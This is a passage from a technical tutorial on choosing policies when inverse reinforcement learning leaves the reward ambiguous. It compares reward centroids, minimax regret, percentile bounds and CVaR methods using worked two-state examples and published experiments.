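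The other two centroids behave the same way when the expert visits every state. Lazzati and Metelli prove that without constraints, an agent that plans on the optimal or Boltzmann centroid plays the expert's preferred action in every state of any target. That action always has the highest reward under the centroid, so the agent has no reason to plan ahead. If someone reversed the steering of a car, the agent would turn the wheel the same way as before and drive off the road. This result is awkward because Lazzati and Metelli motivate IRL by pointing out that transferring the expert's policy directly can fail. The centroid improves on copying the expert only when the target includes unvisited states or constraints, or when the engineer combines log π with ordinary planning.

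That last combination can go against the expert's usual choice even in the source. Suppose the expert in the two-state source plays a1 in s1 70% of the time and, in s2, plays one action 99% of the time. Under log π, staying in s1 returns −0.36 and leaving returns −0.13, because log π is close to zero wherever the expert is predictable. Ordinary planning therefore makes the agent leave. In the source, leaving is correct if the expert is soft-optimal, because such an expert stays in s1 partly for the entropy bonus. In a target with other transitions, the agent may seek out states where the expert was predictable, whether or not the expert valued them.

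One reply to Fu, Luo and Levine is that their method needs an additional assumption to narrow the feasible set, while Lazzati and Metelli justify log π for engineers who have no such assumption to make. An average-case rule can also fail in particular environments and still be the best available on average. But this average depends on centring the values at zero, which amounts to another assumption. In the two-state example, assuming that the reward depends only on the state leads to staying, while assuming that all states are equally valuable on average leads to going. An engineer should choose between these two assumptions by judging whether the expert more probably cared about the state or the action.

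### Other centres

In classification, Bayes point machines also choose a central point from a set of solutions that fit the data equally well. Many weight vectors for a linear classifier usually sort all the training examples correctly. The method uses the centre of mass of these vectors, typically restricted to a fixed length, because a classifier in the middle of the set tends to agree with the majority of the others on new examples. Reward centroids are justified differently, by the return being linear in the reward. As shown earlier, the mean reward can recommend an option that no majority would choose.

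Incenter methods come from inverse optimisation, which aims to infer someone's cost function from decisions that were optimal for them. These methods choose the direction in the feasible set whose angle to the nearest boundary is largest. This makes the choice robust to small errors, and the engineer can find it by optimisation instead of integration. The next section covers the Chebyshev centre, which is a different choice.

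In the two-state source at γ = 0.9, two inequalities define the feasible set:

r11 − 0.1 r12 − 0.9 r21 ≥ 0 and r11 − 0.1 r12 − 0.9 r22 ≥ 0.

By symmetry, the direction furthest from both boundaries is the sum of their coefficients, which gives the reward (1, −0.1, −0.45, −0.45) after rescaling. The centre of mass points in the same direction if the engineer limits the sum of squared rewards instead of each entry separately. Under this reward, staying in the target has a return of −0.1 and going has a return of −0.305, so both methods lead the agent to stay, as the hypercube mean does.

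The reward that gradient ascent finds in maximum-entropy IRL is also a centre of this kind. With a noisy expert, the feasible set is flat, and limiting the sum of squares leaves a round region of it. The centre of that region is the point closest to zero, which is the smallest-norm reward from the previous section.

These centres depend on the units in which the engineer measures each reward. If the engineer halves the unit for the rewards in s2, doubling their numerical values, the incenter becomes (1, −0.1, −0.11, −0.11) when converted back to the original units. Going then returns about 0 and staying returns −0.1, so the agent should go.

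## Testing the chosen policy against the worst case

In the three-candidate example, the posterior mean reward led the agent to stay in s1, even though R1 still had a posterior probability of 0.38 and staying has a regret of 1.82 under R1. A policy can have the lowest average regret and still do very badly under a reward that fits the demonstrations. An engineer can check for this before deployment, then hedge against the bad outcome or ask the expert for more information.

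### A table of regrets

The check takes four steps:

1. Draw a few thousand rewards that fit the demonstrations, either from a posterior or evenly from a bounded part of the feasible set.
2. Plan in the target for each reward and record the best return.
3. Compute each candidate policy's shares of time d(s, a) in the target, and use them to get its return under every reward.
4. Subtract these returns from the best ones and sort the resulting regrets.

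Step 2 takes most of the time, because it solves one MDP per reward. Adding another candidate policy costs very little.

The table below shows the results for the two-state target, with rewards spread evenly over the part of the hypercube that fits the expert's behaviour. As before, the source discount factor tends to 1 and the target's is 0.9. The example is small enough to calculate the figures exactly instead of sampling.

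| Policy in the target | Mean regret | 95th percentile | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.32 | 1.23 | 2 |
| Go, then always play a1 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 2 |
| Go, then play a1 and a2 equally | 0.50 | 1.27 | 2 |
| Hedge | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1.29 |

The hedge puts a weight of 0.645 on going and 0.355 on staying, and plays both actions equally often in s2. Staying has the lowest mean regret because it is optimal for the hypercube mean. But its regret is above 1 for about 10% of the rewards, compared with 1.3% for the hedge.

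A sample gives a poor estimate of the maximum regret in the last column. Staying has a regret above 1.8 under only about one reward in 950, so the largest regret among 1,000 sampled rewards will probably be close to 1.8, below the true maximum of 2. In a larger problem, the worst rewards may be such a small part of the set that no sampled reward comes near them. The mean and the percentile are easier to estimate, but they depend on how the engineer weights the rewards, whereas the true maximum depends only on which rewards are in the set.

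### A confidence bound on the loss

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this kind of table into an upper bound on a policy's loss. They sample rewards with Bayesian IRL, compute the policy's regret under each one and sort the results. The regret 95% of the way up the list is only an estimate of the 95th percentile, so they move further up to allow for sampling error. With N samples and a percentile q, the number of samples below the true percentile has a mean of Nq and a standard deviation of √(Nq(1 − q)). For 95% confidence, they take the regret at position

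k = Nq + 1.645 √(Nq(1 − q)) − ½, rounded up.

In the grid experiments, the sampler ran for 10,000 steps. Dropping the first 100 and keeping every 20th after that left 495 samples. With the regrets sorted from smallest to largest, the formula puts the 95th percentile at position 478 instead of 471, so the bound is the 18th largest regret.

To fix the scale of the rewards, Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the feature weights to add up to 1.

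They tested the method on 200 random grids of 9 × 9 cells with eight types of terrain, where moves went sideways 30% of the time. The policies came from an older IRL algorithm that matches feature counts. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire had already proved a loss bound for that algorithm, so the method's bound could be compared with theirs. The table shows how much each bound exceeded the true loss on average.

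| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Trials in which the bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99th percentile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

No policy can lose more than 10 in these grids, because the best and worst terrain differ by at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Syed and Schapire's bound is therefore correct but useless with so few demonstrations. Brown and Niekum calculate that it would need 23,146 demonstrations to match what their own bound achieves with one. (With eight features, the formula in their appendix gives about 11,800, which is still far too many.)

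A second experiment shows why the bound should account for how well each reward fits. Brown and Niekum recorded 100 steps of safe driving on a simulated motorway and used the recording to rank three policies. One drove safely but preferred the right-hand lane, one ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them. For comparison, they computed a worst-case bound that allows any reward, however poorly it fits the demonstration.

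| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 95th-percentile bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last because it assumes that the demonstrator cares only about the feature on which the policy and the demonstration differ most, here the choice of lane. Collisions take up few time steps, so they hardly affect this bound. The percentile bound ranks the policies correctly because a reward that ignores collisions does not explain why the demonstrator kept avoiding cars.

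The confidence level covers only sampling error, so a wrong model of the demonstrator's behaviour can invalidate the bound. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, Brown and Niekum's bound often fell below the true loss if they assumed a very reliable expert (an inverse temperature of 50). Inverse temperatures between 1 and 10 gave accurate bounds that were still tighter than the worst-case bound. Brown and Niekum also deleted repeated state-action pairs, because frequent repeats distorted the likelihood. In the three-candidate example, that rule would reduce three plays of a1 to one, and the agent would go instead of staying.

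Brown and Niekum evaluated policies in the demonstrator's own environment, although some tests included starting states without a demonstration. If the target environment has different transitions, the engineer has to compute both the best return and the policy's return there, but the rest of the method stays the same.

The bound can also guide improvements to a policy. In a small grid with white and red cells, the demonstration showed that red was worse than white but not by how much. Brown and Niekum changed the policy's action in one state at a time, always choosing the change that most reduced the 99th percentile of regret. The resulting policy avoided red cells, while the policy for the most likely reward was less cautious.

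### Minimising the largest regret

Minimax regret, the most cautious option listed at the start, means choosing the policy whose largest regret over the set of rewards is smallest. It needs no weights on the rewards, but the set must be bounded, for the reason given earlier.

In the two-state example, it picks the hedge. Let w be the weight on going. Two rewards in the set limit what any choice of w can achieve:

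- Under (−1, 1, −1, −1), staying returns 1 and going returns −1, so the hedge has a regret of 2w.
- Under (1, −1, 1, −1), the best policy goes and plays a1 in s2, which returns 1. Going and playing both actions equally returns only 0.1, and staying returns −1, so the hedge has a regret of 1 − 0.1w + (1 − w) = 2 − 1.1w.

Raising w increases the first regret and lowers the second. They are equal when w = 2/3.1, or about 0.645, where both are 1.29. Playing the two actions in s2 unequally would only help an adversary, who could make the less frequent action the good one. With a source discount factor of 0.9, the results are almost the same, with both regrets equal to 1.286 at w = 0.649.

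The agent can implement the hedge by leaving s1 with a probability of about 15% at every step. Under the hypercube mean, going returns 0.175 less than staying, so the hedge lowers the mean return by 0.645 × 0.175, or about 0.11. It also lowers the largest regret by 0.71.

Maximising the lowest return instead of minimising the highest regret would not help choose between policies here. The reward (−1, −1, −1, −1) fits the expert, and every policy returns −1 under it, so all policies have the same worst return. Regret compares each policy with the best one available under the same reward, so every policy has zero regret under this reward, and it does not affect the choice.

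One objection to the hedge is that randomising protects only the average over many runs. An agent that makes one irreversible choice will either go or stay, and the engineer could still regret the outcome by as much as 2. On this view, the coin toss lowers the expected loss without improving any actual outcome. The reply is that the engineer does not know which reward is true, and the coin toss keeps the worst outcome from being certain under either one. This reply is more persuasive for a thousand robots that randomise independently than for a single robot. If the engineer allows only deterministic policies, minimax regret does not help choose between them in the example, because each has a largest regret of 2.

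The rule also doesn't account for how plausible the worst rewards are. Both limiting rewards in the example are corners of the hypercube, and an engineer may consider them absurd. If the engineer excludes them by restricting the reward for a2 in s1 to between −0.5 and 0.5, the best weight on going rises to 0.71 and the largest regret falls to 1.07. The engineer still has to choose these bounds, even though the rule doesn't require a prior.

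### Why the largest regret is hard to find

For a fixed policy π, the largest regret is

max over r of [max J(π′, r) − J(π, r)],

where the inner maximum runs over all policies π′. The best return is convex in r, as noted earlier, and J(π, r) is linear, so the expression in brackets is convex. Minimising a convex function over a convex set is usually easy, because following the slope downhill leads to the lowest point. Maximising one is hard because every corner of the set may be a separate peak. A hypercube with 20 reward entries has about a million corners, and one with 100 has more than 10³⁰.

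Swapping the two maxima helps in small problems. For each alternative policy π′, finding the reward that most favours π′ over π is a linear programme. Only policies that are optimal for some reward matter as alternatives, and *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) describes an algorithm for finding them. The two-state target has three such policies: staying, going and then playing a1, and going and then playing a2. Three linear programmes are therefore enough, but the number of policies can grow exponentially with the number of states.

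*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes a method that avoids listing every policy or corner by keeping a short list of rewards and alternating between two problems. The first, a linear programme, finds the policy that minimises the maximum regret over the list. The second searches the whole set for the reward under which that policy has the largest regret, and adds it to the list. When the search finds no reward with larger regret than those already on the list, the policy is optimal.

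Suppose the list for the two-state target starts with R1 alone. The first policy is to go, and the search finds (−1, 1, −1, −1), under which going has a regret of 2. After this reward is added, the next policy is a mixture of going and staying. If the mixture always plays a1 in s2, the search then finds (1, −1, −1, 1), where a1 is the bad action. The next policy switches to a2, and the search finds (1, −1, 1, −1). Once all three rewards are on the list, the linear programme returns the hedge.

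Finding the worst reward is still hard. The 2012 method writes the search as a mixed-integer programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and such programmes can take exponential time to solve. In its experiments, the method made relatively few additions to the list. Treating each step separately works as a shortcut for maximising the lowest return, but not here, because it would let the adversary set the rewards independently at each step.

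Results on related problems suggest that no method will be fast in every case. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) proves that finding a mixture's largest expected regret is NP-hard when costs can range over a general convex set, even if the underlying problem is easy to solve when the costs are known. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves that finding a single minimax-regret policy for a list of MDPs is NP-hard. That proof relies on the MDPs having different transitions, so it does not cover an engineer who knows the target's transitions and is unsure only about the reward.

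With known transitions and a finite sample of rewards, the problem is easy to solve. The engineer plans once for each sampled reward, then solves one linear programme for the shares d(s, a) that minimise the largest gap. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) also replaces the full set with samples, and notes that the samples need to cover the possibilities, though not in proportion to their probabilities. However, the engineer has no guarantee about rewards outside the sample.

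### The best single reward

Lazzati and Metelli apply the same idea to any use of a learned reward. In their robustness framework, the engineer chooses the output the task requires, such as a policy, a number or a reward function, to minimize its largest loss over the feasible set. They call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback. If it is more than the engineer can tolerate, they need more feedback or have to accept a weaker guarantee. For planning in the two-state target, the uninformativeness of the demonstrations is 1.29.

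If the output has to be a reward function, the best choice is a Chebyshev centre of the feasible set, which is a reward whose largest loss against any member of the set is as small as possible. The geometric equivalent is the centre of the smallest circle that encloses a shape, with distance in place of loss. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this centre may lie outside the feasible set, whereas almost all earlier work looked for a reward inside it.

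One of their examples has three actions, and its feasible set is all weighted averages of (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). The third action is never more than 0.5 worse than the best, while each of the others can be 1 worse. However, no reward in the set makes the third action the only optimal one. Even at the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), all three actions tie, so a planner might choose one of the other two. A planner given a reward such as (0, 0, 1) will always choose the third action, even though that cannot be the expert's true reward.

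The centre can lie outside the set for ordinary distances too. One example is the set of all weighted averages of (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), where the distance between two rewards is their largest difference in any entry. Each entry ranges from −1 to 1 across the set, so the centre is (0, 0, 0), the only point within 1 of every reward. This point is outside the set because the entries of every reward in the set add up to at least 1.

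In the two-state target, an engineer who plans on one reward and accepts any optimal policy cannot guarantee a regret below 2, even with the Chebyshev centre. This is because every reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, and every deterministic policy in this target has a largest regret of 2. To get 1.29, the engineer has to choose the policy directly.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much more return one given policy earns than another under the unknown reward. This is an easier problem than choosing a policy. For two fixed policies, the difference in return is linear in the reward, so the algorithm only has to find its lowest and highest values over the feasible set. The best estimate is their midpoint, and its error is at most half the range. Both searches are convex problems, and Lazzati and Metelli prove that the numbers of samples and iterations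 needed grow polynomially with the size of the problem.

They illustrate it with a simulated three-lane road containing balls, squares and triangles. Alice values balls at 0.7, squares at 0.1 and triangles at 0.2, but the learner does not know this. From a mixture of six demonstrations and comparisons, it has to estimate how much more return Alice gets over five steps from always steering right than from always steering left.

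| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Lowest difference that fits the feedback | −0.62 |
| Highest difference that fits the feedback | 1.02 |
| Rob-ReL's estimate | 0.2 |
| Largest possible error | 0.82 |
| True difference | 0.39 |

The actual error was 0.19, well within the bound. A method that picked an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. But the range includes zero, so the feedback did not determine which policy Alice prefers. The experiment used the exact policies and transitions, and it illustrates the method more than it tests it.

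### Between the average and the worst case

A policy that maximises mean return can still do disastrously under some reward functions. Optimising for the worst case guards against this, but the choice of policy can then depend entirely on one absurd reward function. CVaR, the average return over the worst few per cent of reward functions, is a compromise because it counts an extreme reward function only in proportion to its weight.

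It also has an advantage over the percentile that Brown and Niekum bound. A percentile does not register how bad the outcomes beyond it are, and Brown and colleagues note that finding the policy with the best percentile is NP-hard. CVaR avoids both problems. For N equally likely sampled rewards, the average return over the worst share q is the maximum over σ of

σ − (1/(qN)) Σ max(0, σ − J(π, rᵢ)).

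The best σ is the return at the edge of the worst share, and the sum measures how far the bad cases fall below it. This expression is concave in the policy's shares of time, so the engineer can maximise it, or a weighted combination of it and the mean, with one linear programme. BROIL uses this approach to avoid the difficult search for a worst reward.

In the earlier example with weights of 0.4 on R1 and 0.6 on R2, the best policy for CVaR was a mixture of going and staying. BROIL selects that mixture if the weight on the mean is below about 0.84 and selects staying otherwise. The policy changes in one jump with only two rewards, but it usually changes in smaller steps with thousands of samples, as it did in the machine-repair test.

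Brown and colleagues also compared BROIL with maximum-entropy IRL and LPAL in the grid world mentioned earlier, where the single demonstration crosses only white cells and so gives little information about how bad red cells are. They sampled 2,000 reward functions with Bayesian IRL and used the worst 5% as the tail. Maximum-entropy IRL produced a highly random policy that sometimes crossed red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit. LPAL, which guards against the worst reward by matching the demonstrator's feature counts, produced a policy that avoided red cells but was also very random and did not always reach the exit quickly.

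When the researchers measured risk relative to the demonstrator's return, BROIL did better than the other two methods both on average and in the tail. But they scored every method on the posterior that BROIL had optimised, rather than on a chosen true reward. The comparison therefore shows that BROIL achieves its own objective, but not how it performs if the posterior is wrong.

BROIL's linear programme needs a finite set of states and known transitions. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* replaces the linear programme with gradient steps, which also work with continuous states and unknown dynamics.

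Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more cautious rule in their work on inverse reward design. Their robot samples rewards from its posterior and plans for the worst of them. They compared two versions. One scores the whole route under the single sampled reward that makes it worst, while the other takes the worst sampled reward separately at every step. If a route crosses both lava and a marsh, the second version can penalise both heavily, even if no single sampled reward penalises both.

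The step-by-step version gives an adversary too much power in minimax regret, yet it worked better in their tests. They suggest this is because their sample of rewards was small and approximate. Judging a whole route correctly requires one sampled reward that is pessimistic about every type of terrain at once, whereas the step-by-step rule needs only one pessimistic sample for each type.

In the test environment, Lavaland, the robot trained on maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass, then moved to maps with 5% lava. In the simpler version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain type. In the harder one, it received 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer's reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers converted it into a reward based on the 50 numbers, either by linear regression on 1,000 examples of each known terrain or by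 training a terrain classifier.

The cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that took the designer's reward literally, both with separate indicators and with regression. It did worse with the classifier, which had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target and sometimes labelled lava as a target. Caution about the reward could not fully make up for these labelling errors. A related test used two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed about lava, which one of them registered as a target. The cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

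Developers who train language models on human comparisons face a similar choice, because reward models trained on the same data can disagree about new text. Averaging the models' scores corresponds to planning on a mean reward, and taking the lowest score corresponds to planning for the worst case. In 2023, Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger found that taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, almost eliminated over-optimisation when they selected the best of many sampled answers. The same year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduced exploitation of the models' errors but did not eliminate it, because all the models could share an error. Taking the lowest score also has the reference-point problem described earlier, because comparisons determine each model's scores only up to an added constant for each prompt.

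### Asking for the right demonstration

If the mean selects staying, the centroid selects going and minimax regret selects a mixture, the demonstrations do not contain enough information to choose between staying and going. Another demonstration may help more than further argument about the criteria, if the engineer asks for one that informs that choice.

In 2018, Brown, Cui and Niekum used the percentile bound to choose which demonstrations to request, in a method called risk-aware active IRL. The method computes a high percentile of the current policy's regret from each possible starting state, and the engineer requests a demonstration from the state where this is highest. The engineer can stop when the percentile is acceptably low for every starting state. The environment-design method of Kleine Buening and colleagues instead changes the environment in which the expert acts.

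Lazzati and Metelli propose a cautious version that needs no probabilities. For each possible question, the engineer calculates the uninformativeness that would remain after the least helpful answer, then asks the question with the lowest result. The table shows their rule applied to the two-state example with an optimal expert and the hypercube bounds.

| Extra demonstration | Largest regret of the best policy afterwards | Choice by the hypercube mean |
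|---|---|---|
| Source, starting in s1 again | 1.29 | Stay |
| Source, starting in s2 | 1.00 | Go |
| Target, starting in s1 | 0 | Copy the expert |

A second recording from s1 adds no information. A demonstration in the target would settle the choice, but the expert may be unable to work there, or the engineer may have to build a simulator first.

The demonstration from s2 is easier to collect and shows which of the two actions there is better. The agent no longer has to split its time between them, so the best policy gives going a weight of 0.5 and has a largest regret of 1. The demonstration also changes which policy is best under the mean reward. If the expert plays a1 in s2, the mean reward becomes (0.5, 0, 0, −0.5), and going returns 0.05 while staying returns 0. Because this margin is small and the mean regret of going is still 0.27, the engineer would have good reason to ask for the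 demonstration in the target as well.
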